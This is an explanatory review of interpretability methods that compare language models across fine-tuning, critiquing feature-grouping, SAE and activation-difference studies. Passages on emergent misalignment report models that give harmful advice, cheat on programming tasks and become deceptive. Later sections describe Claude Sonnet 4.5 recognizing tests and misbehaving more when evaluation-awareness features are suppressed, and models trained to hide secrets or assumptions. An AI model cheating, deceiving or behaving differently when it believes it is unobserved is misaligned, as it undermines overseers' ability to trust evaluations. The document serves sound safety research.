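*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Meta-Autointerp, a method for grouping features and naming the groups with a language model. The researchers developed it to study how Qwen3-235B, a large open model, changed while learning to play Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of negotiation, alliances and betrayal. They trained the model by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful play. Their main analysis covers 900 game records from 25 successive stages of one successful training run.

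Yan and colleagues got their features by passing the game records through a different model, Gemma 3 27B, and a published dictionary of 262,000 features. The results therefore describe what the trained model wrote, not how its own activations changed.

For each feature, they summarized its activity in every game and measured how strongly that activity correlated with the training stage. A language model then explained the features with the strongest correlations and rated each from 1 to 5 for how much it revealed about the player's behavior. They dropped features rated below 3. A language model grouped the rest into themes, separating features whose activity rose during training from those whose activity fell, and described each theme. One theme was adopting a Napoleonic persona with royal titles.

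Yan and colleagues tested these themes in three ways, alongside single features and hypotheses that a language model wrote after reading summaries of the games.

| Source of the hypotheses | Significant in the automated test | Experts found helpful | Experts found clear | Raised readers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped features | 26 of 29 (90%) | 85% | 83% | 7 of 12 |
| Single features | 9 of 20 (45%) | 63% | 72% | Not tested |
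| Summaries of games | 3 of 14 (21%) | 90% | 86% | 1 of 6 |

In the automated test, language models read two short excerpts, one from early in training and one from late, and judged which came later, both with and without the hypothesis. A hypothesis passed if it significantly improved their accuracy. The Napoleon theme raised accuracy by 47 percentage points.

The 90% is weaker evidence than it appears because of how the researchers chose the excerpts. If a theme was supposed to increase, they took the late excerpt from passages where its features fired and the early one at random. Suppose training has no effect on royal titles, which appear in 10% of excerpts at every stage. The late excerpt would still always contain them, while the early one would contain them 10% of the time. A judge who believed royal titles increase would be right about 95% of the time. The test therefore mainly shows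 that the description fits the passages where the features fire.

Yan and colleagues also tried choosing both excerpts at random, and the average gains changed little. But they report this comparison only for single features and summaries, whose average gains were about 8 points, not for grouped features. The 45% for single features is also hard to reconcile with the paper's three listed examples, none of which has a p-value below 0.05.

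The researchers ran the other two tests with people. In one, three developers of the Diplomacy environment rated the hypotheses for helpfulness and clarity without knowing which method had produced them. In the other, 32 volunteers did the excerpt task themselves. Seven of the 12 themes raised their accuracy, by up to 52 points for a theme about claiming territory. The other five lowered it, by up to 28 points for a theme about negotiating in foreign languages. Several of the excerpt pairs for that theme contained no foreign language, so the hint could not help with those pairs.

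These figures are rough because the study collected only 277 answers for 18 hypotheses. If half were given without the hint, each hypothesis has about eight answers with it, and guessing alone would typically move the accuracy by about 18 points. If none of the 12 themes had any effect, seven or more would still show an improvement about 39% of the time. The paper also seems to compare every theme with one shared average, since the reported differences all imply the same accuracy without a hint, about 48%. Some of the gains and losses may only reflect easier or harder excerpts. The study shows that expert ratings are a poor guide to usefulness, since the experts rated the summary hypotheses highest and only one of the six helped the volunteers.

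In another experiment, Yan and colleagues added ten of the hypotheses, with examples, to the instructions of an untrained model. Its average score rose from 38.2 to 43.7, and they report p = 0.006. That p-value matches a calculation with 20 games per condition, but they played ten. With ten games, p is between 0.05 and 0.07, so the improvement is plausible but not well established.

### Selecting features before grouping them

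The filter for interest partly determines what the summary can contain. The rating instructions give the highest score to bugs, failures and significant learned behavior, and the lowest to formatting and punctuation. The features that remain will therefore mostly be about strategy, personas and errors, and the summary would omit a change in punctuation even if it were the largest change from training.

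The filter also makes the comparison of 90% with 45% less direct, because the researchers applied it to the grouped features but not to the single ones. When they filtered the single features too, more of them passed the automated test, but still a smaller share than among the groups. When they grouped features without filtering them, about as many groups passed as before. Grouping therefore seems to help. An analyst could group all the changed features, report how many groups there are, and only then filter them to choose which to discuss.

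Grouping features after selection has the same flaw as clustering only the most changed features, because every member of a group is certain to have changed. Here, they also all changed in the same direction. The Napoleon theme consists of four features that became more active during training. The dictionary may hold five features about royalty and empire or 100, and the others may have stayed the same or become less active. Four increases would be a strong pattern among five features but unremarkable among 100, especially since about 60% of all features correlated positively with training stage.

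An analyst can find the missing total by counting the features in the whole dictionary that fit the description. A fair p-value would still require new data, ideally from a second successful run. That run would also show whether the Napoleonic persona was peculiar to the first.

Some changes need no grouping. Yan and colleagues compared a successful training run with one that failed to improve. A classifier using 20 features could tell the two apart from stage 6, three stages before their rewards diverged. Almost all of the signal came from one feature, which responded to the command that ends a phase of the game. Only the successful model had learned to use that command. Averaging the 20 features would have hidden most of this difference. If the other 19 features did not differ between the runs, and all 20 had independent noise of equal size, the average would show the difference $\sqrt{20}\approx4.5$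 times less clearly than the single feature. An analysis of sets should therefore always include a short list of the largest individual changes.

### What to report with a theme

A theme's name is a claim, and readers need enough detail to check it. For the invented Financial risk set, the entry might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name | Features for financial risk are more active |
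| Members | All 60 feature numbers and labels, and the dictionary they come from |
| Direction | 13 rose, 2 fell, 45 did not change |
| Share that changed | 25%, against 8% of the background |
| Merged with | Investment advice (12 of 50 changed, 40 features shared) |
| What would contradict it | No increase on new prompts about money, or the same increase in control fine-tunes |

The list of members has to include the features that didn't change. Without them, a reader can't calculate what share of the members changed or notice that the 15 changed features have something narrower in common, such as cryptocurrency. The direction should be a count of how many features rose and how many fell, as with a squared score.

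The name should not go beyond the evidence. "Gives reckless financial advice" would be a poor name for this set, because features for financial risk would also become more active in a model that had learned to warn people about risk. If the analyst wants to make the stronger claim, the entry needs a stricter test that could contradict it, such as checking whether the model's advice is riskier than before.

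It is best to write down what evidence would contradict a theme before looking for that evidence. Yan and colleagues describe a case where this would have been easy. Their reward system gave the model a small reward for each message it sent, and one feature suggested that the model had started to send duplicates. Another suggested that it was writing duplicate diary entries, which were not rewarded. The researchers counted both kinds of duplicate with a simple text search and found that both became more common late in training. If the number of duplicate diary entries had stayed flat, they would have had to drop that part of the claim, however convincing the feature looked.

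## Testing themes against behavior and simpler methods

A text search was enough to check for duplicate diary entries because the claim was about the text. A theme such as "features for financial risk are more active" describes the inside of a model, but a developer needs to know how the model's behavior will change. A statistically sound theme can still lead the developer to predict the wrong change.

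### How a real change can mislead

Labels usually describe the texts on which a feature fires, so they often name a topic. A significant result therefore can't show whether the model now encourages something or warns against it, as with the financial-risk set.

Labels can also leave out what a feature does to the output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives an example from Llama 3.1 8B, using a neuron built into the model rather than a feature from a separately trained dictionary. The neuron pushes the model toward the token "John" in prompts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in prompts about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John, so an analyst who sorted neurons by such descriptions would probably put it in the wrong set. Other units may fire strongly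 but have almost no effect because later layers make little use of them.

An analyst can test a theme by using it to predict how the two models will differ on new prompts, or by changing the features directly and observing the output. The analyst can also test the method that produced the theme by running it on a model deliberately trained to have a particular behavior and checking whether that behavior appears among the themes. Prediction and intervention can give different results. A feature that fires on the pipe characters of a table would predict very well which model draws more tables, but suppressing it might not stop the model from drawing them, since the feature may only respond to characters already in the text.

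### Predicting new answers

Kempf and colleagues based their evaluation on prediction. Two models answered 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. In the method based only on language models, a language model lists how each pair of answers differs. Software then groups similar differences, and a language model summarizes each group as a hypothesis of the form "model A does X more". The SAE method draws hypotheses from the features whose frequency differs most.

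A judge, also a language model, then read pairs of answers to 500 new prompts. For each pair $i$, let $J_i$ be 1 if the behavior applies more to the model that the hypothesis names, −1 if it applies more to the other model, and 0 if it applies to neither. The frequency and accuracy of a hypothesis over $n$ pairs are

$$f=\frac{|\{i:J_i\neq 0\}|}{n},\qquad \text{acc}=\frac{|\{i:J_i=1\}|}{|\{i:J_i\neq 0\}|}$$

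Kempf and colleagues also had three language models rate each hypothesis from 1 to 5 for how interesting and how abstract it was. Such ratings are weak evidence of whether a hypothesis is useful, as the user studies of Meta-Autointerp showed, but readers can use them to compare the two methods' styles.

Earlier work scored each hypothesis by the difference in how often the two models show the behavior. This difference is approximately $f(2\,\text{acc}-1)$, where $f$ is frequency and acc is accuracy, so the score mixes the two. The first two rows of the table come from the study, and the third is invented.

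| Hypothesis | Frequency | Accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives harmful advice | 3.4% | 100% | 3.4 points |
| States false facts | 26.5% | 72.0% | 11.7 points |
| Sounds more confident | 100% | 51.7% | 3.4 points |

The first and third hypotheses have the same difference, but the evidence for the first is much stronger. It applied to 3.4% of the 500 prompts, or about 17, and its prediction of the model was correct every time. Guessing would do that about once in 130,000 attempts, but it would match the third hypothesis's result about 22% of the time.

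The harmful-advice hypothesis concerns a version of Qwen2.5 7B that other researchers had trained on risky financial advice. Because only 17 prompts were relevant, the hypothesis's true accuracy could be as low as 84% at 95% confidence. The 3.4% frequency is low partly because WildChat covers every subject and few people in it ask for the kind of advice the model gives badly, so it isn't a measure of danger. It is more useful for planning how many prompts to test. Five correct predictions out of five would happen by luck 3% of the time, and finding five relevant prompts at this frequency takes about 150 prompts. For a behavior that applies to one prompt in 1,000, it would take about 5,000.

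Both methods detected this model's harmful advice, although the SAE method described it partly as more use of connecting words such as "as" and "or" in sentences that encourage harm. It also found a preference for aggressive, fast-growth strategies. Only the method based on language models found that the fine-tuned model's answers were far shorter, averaging 68.1 tokens compared with 495.8. Shortening answers sevenfold changes the share of answers in which thousands of features appear, but no single feature has to represent shortness. This is probably why the SAE method missed the largest difference between the models.

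In the comparison of the two Gemini versions, both methods detected the extra tables. The language-model hypothesis ("uses tables to present organized and structured information") scored 3.0 for abstraction, while the SAE hypothesis, which described pipes and hyphens, scored 1.33. The judge's frequency for the table hypothesis was 11.4%, close to the 13.2-point rise that a text search found. The SAE method described mathematical notation more explicitly, and a search confirmed that the share of answers with typeset equations had risen from 5.2% to 11.1%. Across all experiments, the two methods were about equally accurate, but the language-model method gave consistently more abstract descriptions.

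Neither method uses the internals of the models it compares. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) belongs to a third model, the reader, which processes their finished answers. The study is therefore evidence about how well SAEs describe text, but it doesn't show whether measuring feature differences inside Qwen would have revealed more.

### Why an earlier comparison favored SAEs

*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* reported more favorable results with the same kind of reader model. The team passed answers through Llama 3.3 70B and a dictionary of 65,536 features, then counted the share of answers in which each feature fired. A language model turned the largest differences into at most ten hypotheses. The team compared each of three recent models, including Grok-4, with nine others. They also compared a model fine-tuned to handle images with the language model it came from, and Gemini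 2.5 Flash with and without a note that it was being evaluated or deployed.

A judge then checked every answer for each hypothesized property. On average, the SAE hypotheses showed larger differences in frequency than hypotheses from two language-model methods. For example, Grok-4 clarified ambiguities 20 percentage points more often and invited further interaction 46 percentage points more often. The language-model methods also cost two to eight times as much, partly because they must reread the answers for every new comparison, while the SAE method can reuse stored feature activities.

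The two studies' results probably disagree mainly because they scored hypotheses differently. Only one used the average difference in frequency, which favors properties that are common and easy to spot in a single answer. The SAE hypotheses were of that kind ("asking clarifying question"), whereas the language models proposed broader qualities such as "flawed reasoning", which a judge may find hard to recognize. Both studies found this difference between the two kinds of hypotheses.

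The two studies also used different versions of the methods. Both teams based their language-model methods on work by Dunlap and colleagues, but Kempf and colleagues describe theirs as improved. Kempf and colleagues also modified the SAE method by letting the reader see the prompt along with the answer. The advantage in the earlier study was clearest when one model was compared with nine others, which Kempf and colleagues did not test. They also measured frequency and accuracy on new prompts, while the earlier study appears to have scored the same answers that had suggested the hypotheses.

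SAEs keep their cost advantage, since Kempf and colleagues compared quality, not price. Some evidence suggests that SAEs are also more consistent. The earlier team hid ten texts with odd combinations, such as Croatian with lots of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The SAE method found the combinations, but a language model found them only in some runs, depending on the order of the texts. For two models and a few thousand answers, the language-model method is a sensible place to start because it gives readable statements about behavior. SAEs become more attractive with many models or when the analyst wants to find a narrow pattern.

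The choice of dictionary matters especially for safety work. Only 61,521 of the 65,536 features in the reader's dictionary had labels. The team suggests this may be because Goodfire, which trained the dictionary, had removed many features for harmful content. An auditor using this dictionary could miss harmful behavior because the relevant features were unavailable.

### Recovering a behavior that researchers planted

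Predicting behavior from themes can show that a theme is false, but not that one is missing, as Kempf and colleagues acknowledge. Geistlinger and colleagues could use a disease database to decide which gene sets a good method should rank highly. For language models, the closest substitute is a behavior deliberately trained into the model.

Kempf and colleagues' other test model was a version of Gemma 2 9B trained to assume that the user is female without saying so. Neither method revealed this assumption. Both showed that the fine-tuned model gave shorter, less detailed answers and sometimes repeated itself or stopped early. These were real side effects of the training. A control fine-tune without the gender assumption might have shown the same decline, and the analysts could then have set it aside.

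The researchers looked into the failure and found that the model had never stated its assumption in the collected answers, and that few of the prompts gave it a reason to. No method that analyzes only these answers could have found it, so the test is better evidence about the prompts than about SAEs. Methods that analyze activations have a better chance. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. The descriptions mention traits of the user that the model could infer from context, including gender. This would be a natural method to try on the Gemma model.

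The largest recovery test skipped dictionaries altogether. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 fine-tuned models based on seven different models. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six gave bad advice, six were hiding a secret word, and one had come to love cats after training on nothing but number sequences. The team's method, the Activation Difference Lens, averages the difference between the two models' activations at each of the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary web texts:

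$$\bar\delta_j=\frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_{s}\left(x^{\text{ft}}_{s,j}-x^{\text{base}}_{s,j}\right),\qquad j=1,\dots,5$$

These texts are unrelated to the fine-tuning. To interpret $\bar\delta_j$, the researchers insert a scaled copy of it at the last token of a short, meaningless prompt and record which tokens the model predicts next, a technique called Patchscope. They also use it to steer the model's output. For the model with a preference for cats, the predicted tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When steered, the model answered a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with text about a "cozy cat coffee".

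GPT-5 received these results, could send five prompts to both models, and had to say what the fine-tuning was about. It identified the broad objective for 91% of the models, compared with 39% when it had 50 prompts but no results. With the activation differences and no prompts, it identified the objective for 82%. This standard was lenient, since naming the topic, such as cake baking, was enough for the models with false facts. The advantage remained under a stricter standard that also required details, with success rates of 30% with the results and 1% without them.

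This is a strong result for a method that needs no training, labels or feature sets. But the same study gives a reason to distrust it, along with every other recovery test on models like these. The researchers suspected that narrow fine-tuning teaches a model to encode the training subject all the time, because every training example shares that subject and the model can reduce its error this way. To test this, they replaced the component of the fine-tuned model's activations along $\bar\delta$ with the base model's. Predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models tested, but predictions on ordinary text got better in two, which is what overfitting would produce.

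Mixing ordinary text into the training data weakened the trace that fine-tuning left. Adding one ordinary document for every ten about the false facts made a large difference, and with equal amounts of each, the agent's average grade never rose above the lowest passing grade. One small Llama model also learned the false facts less well, so mixing weakened the behavior there as well as the trace. Broad fine-tuning of the kind that turns a base model into a chat assistant left little or no trace.

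Delta-Crosscoder's success on all ten quirks, reported by Kassem and colleagues, may therefore overstate how well it would do on an ordinary commercial model. A fairer recovery test would mix the training data for the planted behavior with plenty of unrelated data, confirm that the model still shows the behavior, and then run the analysis.

### Turning features up and down

Steering with OpenAI's "toxic persona" feature was enough to make GPT-4o misbehave. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* shows how the researchers narrowed a dictionary of 2.1 million features to that one, and how much the ranking by feature difference helped.

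They trained nine models on incorrect advice or insecure code, then measured how much each feature's average activity had risen on 44 prompts that tend to elicit misaligned answers. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 features that had risen most, and kept the ten that produced the most misaligned answers while leaving no more than 10% of answers incoherent.

Ranked by how much they had risen, those ten features were in places 10, 31, 55, 89, 249, 269, 274, 340, 401 and 573. The toxic persona, in tenth place, had the strongest effect, and none of the nine features above it made the final ten. The ranking was still informative, because if it were unrelated to the effect of steering, all ten would fall in the top 573 of 1,000 only about 0.4% of the time. But an analyst who read just the first 100 entries would have seen only four of the ten.

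Six of the ten relate to sarcasm or something close to it, such as scathing reviews and descriptions of what not to do. This looks like a theme, but to know whether sarcasm was enriched, we would also need its share among the other 990 candidates.

Subtracting the same features from the misaligned models made them behave better. This result is more convincing than the first, because the researchers had picked the features for their effect on the original model, and the best of 1,000 would look good there partly by luck. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* repeated the approach in four open models. Steering with single features produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time in aligned models and brought misaligned models close to their original rates of misalignment. It also found that features related to safety and to being an assistant had weakened. OpenAI's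 researchers could not have listed such features, because they ranked only by increases.

The activity of the toxic persona feature also rose before a behavioral test detected misalignment. It rose substantially when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. The score became clearly positive only at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. That model scored 0% on the main misalignment test but had become more deceptive on other tests. However, a developer would need to know how much the feature's activity rises in harmless fine-tunes before using it as an alarm.

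OpenAI's researchers call this a relatively easy case. They already knew what the misbehavior was, had prompts that brought it out and a grader that recognized it, and were studying a short, narrow fine-tuning. As a partial check, they ranked the features again on the fine-tuning data alone, without the 44 prompts, and the toxic persona and three sarcasm features remained in the top 100. But to find out which of those features affect behavior, they still needed a known behavior to measure.

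Any strong push on a model's activations can change its answers, so steering also needs a comparison. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) requires a random intervention of the same size. It also extracts its persona directions before anyone trains a misaligned model, so the directions can't simply describe what the training did. OpenAI's other 990 candidates are a rough comparison for the ten, but they are not random, since all of them had risen.

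### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In the experiments so far, researchers had deliberately made the models worse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 applies the same sequence to a model intended for release, comparing internal representations at different points in training and then intervening on some of them.

The theme was evaluation awareness, meaning that the model recognizes when it is being tested. According to the summary in *Tim Hua's Shortform*, features related to evaluations fired more often as post-training went on, and one of them was labeled "AI safety". Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that the features responded to a series of emails designed to tempt the model into blackmail. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the features, the model mentioned being tested much less often and sometimes misbehaved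 more. Anthropic concluded that the model's recognition of tests "influences some of its alignment-relevant behavior", even when the model doesn't mention it.

This theme passed an intervention test, but the result has two possible explanations. A feature labeled "AI safety" might represent the suspicion that a scenario is artificial, and suppressing it could make the model misbehave because it no longer treats the scenario as being watched. Or the feature might represent the subject of AI safety, and suppressing it could cause misbehavior because safety then has less influence on the model's output. The drop in remarks about being tested fits the first explanation better. Suppressing the same features in conversations that look nothing like tests would help separate the two, since only the second explanation predicts worse behavior there.

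The theme is also weaker evidence about the model's character than it might seem. Sonnet 4.5 was at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models even with the features suppressed, according to Transformer. Later models show the same pattern. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their verbal descriptions of activations in an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested without stating it. Anthropic's 2026 assessment of Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model mentions evaluations significantly more than earlier ones did, and that its internal representations seem largely able to distinguish tests from real use. The effects on behavior have so far been modest, so a large and repeatable change in features can accompany a small change in what a model does.

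### A few features or many small changes?

If a few features accounted for each behavior, an analyst could read just the top of the ranked list of features, and feature sets would add little. The evidence from steering supports this possibility less strongly than it appears to.

OpenAI's researchers compared the kinds of misbehavior they got by steering with each feature to those of the fine-tuned models. Steering with the toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, which a satire feature did produce. No fine-tuned model's mixture of misbehavior matched that of any single feature, so several features must be involved. The researchers set the steering strength based on when the model became incoherent, and that strength may be far greater than the change fine-tuning made to the feature. The steering results therefore show that a feature can cause the behavior,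 but they don't establish that it did so in the fine-tuned models.

A more direct experiment would start from the misaligned model, set the ten features back to their original activity token by token, and measure how much misbehavior remained. It would then do the opposite, restoring every feature except the ten. If most of the misbehavior disappeared in the first test and remained in the second, the ten features would account for most of it. If it remained in the first test, the rest of the dictionary would matter, and pooling many small changes would be worthwhile. Suppressing several evaluation features together in Sonnet 4.5 leaves the same question open.

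The Activation Difference Lens suggests a third possibility, in which thousands of features change because of one underlying change. Suppose fine-tuning adds the same vector $\delta$ to every activation. The input to feature $i$ then changes by

$$w_i\cdot(x+\delta)-w_i\cdot x=w_i\cdot\delta$$

Activation vectors in Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 entries, so two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about ±0.02. $\delta$ therefore slightly raises or lowers the input to nearly every feature, and has a larger effect on the few that point in a similar direction. This single change looks like a long list of small ones. If a test treated the features as independent evidence, a set whose features tend to point partly along $\delta$ could be highly significant.

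An analyst can check whether several themes come from the same shift by taking the fine-tuned model's activations, removing their component along the average difference from the base model, and repeating the enrichment test. Minder and Dumas's team removed this component in their work. Themes that vanish all come from the same shift, so the summary should report them as one finding. The remaining themes reflect changes that depend on the text.

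### Comparing neurons instead of features

Comparing the model's own neurons is another way to avoid dictionaries. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) studies layers in which each neuron adds a fixed vector to the model's activations, multiplied by how active the neuron is. Fine-tuning usually leaves the number and order of the neurons unchanged, so neuron 2,760 of a layer in the fine-tuned model can be compared with neuron 2,760 of the same layer in the base model. Because no dictionary is trained, the comparison doesn't depend on a dictionary's training seed, and there is no sparsity penalty that could make a concept shared by both models look new.

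Shone and Dunlap compared neurons one by one in models with backdoors, emergent misalignment or preferences learned from unrelated data. They found that fine-tuning reused functions the neurons had acquired in pretraining, which agrees with what Galichin and colleagues found for SAE features. The comparison helped an auditor find hidden behaviors. Neurons worked about as well as trained methods for steering. They were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labeled examples, but generally better than searches for keywords or similar passages.

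Researchers turned to dictionaries because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Shone and Dunlap answer that what matters is what a neuron adds to the output at a given moment. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested descriptions of neurons in a recent Qwen model. A judge given only a neuron's description could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage. The passages where it didn't fire were random text, which makes the task fairly easy, so this figure isn't comparable with the much lower rates at which text written from an SAE feature's label activated that feature. The paper also reports that setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. A strong activation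 can also change by a small amount, so this result doesn't show that small changes can be ignored.

*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) gives a less encouraging result. It compares a base model with a version trained to reason at length, using a sparse network trained to capture what changed. A language model classified about 8% of that network's features as specific to reasoning, compared with about 3% of the models' own neurons both before and after the reasoning training. An analyst who sorted neurons into categories would have concluded that little had changed. But individual neurons could have changed even though the share stayed the same, so this is stronger evidence against tallying neuron descriptions than against Shone and Dunlap's one-by-one comparison.

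Using neurons instead of dictionary features for enrichment testing would remove some of the variation that comes from the dictionary, but an analyst would still have to group the neurons into sets by description, joint activity or effect on the output. The "John" neuron shows that grouping by description and grouping by effect on the output can give different sets.

### Would a random dictionary do as well?

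A dictionary can have convincing labels and good reconstructions without having found the concepts the model uses. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first tested this on artificial data whose true features they knew. They created 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each data point from about 20 of them. They trained four kinds of autoencoder with the correct dictionary size and number of active features.

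When every direction was equally common, three of the four sparse autoencoders explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. BatchTopK, for example, recovered three out of 3,200. TopK, which allows a fixed number of features for each input, recovered 99.9%. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, all four explained about 71% of the variance. TopK then recovered 43% of the directions and the others 7–9%, almost all of them among the most frequent.

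Real concepts are probably not random directions packed this tightly, so the exact figures may not apply to them. The bias toward frequent concepts is more worrying for a set analysis, because a rare but dangerous behavior may have no feature of its own to put in a set. BatchTopK stopped shared concepts from looking exclusive in crosscoders, but given its poor score here, fixing that error doesn't guarantee that the features are the right ones.

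Korznikov and colleagues then trained dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B with some parts fixed at random values. In one version the decoder directions stayed random, and in another the encoder did. In a third, the decoder directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. The researchers summarize the results like this:

| Measure | Partly random dictionary | Fully trained dictionary |
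|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability of features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting known concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing facts | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The small loss in variance explained matches what the paper reports for the third version, which is the least random. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with some other direction, compared with about 0.02 by chance, so these features could still learn a lot. The results mean that high scores on these standard tests are poor evidence that a dictionary has found the model's own concepts. They don't mean that an untrained dictionary is as good as a trained one, because half of the autoencoder was trained even in the other two versions.

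An analyst could test themes the same way by training a second dictionary with fixed random decoder directions, labeling its features, building sets by the same procedure and running the same enrichment test. If "financial risk" were just as strongly enriched in this dictionary, the theme could still describe a real difference between the models and might predict their answers. But the analyst would have no grounds for saying that fine-tuning had strengthened a separate concept of financial risk inside the model. A language model that reads pairs of answers might also have found the same difference with less work.
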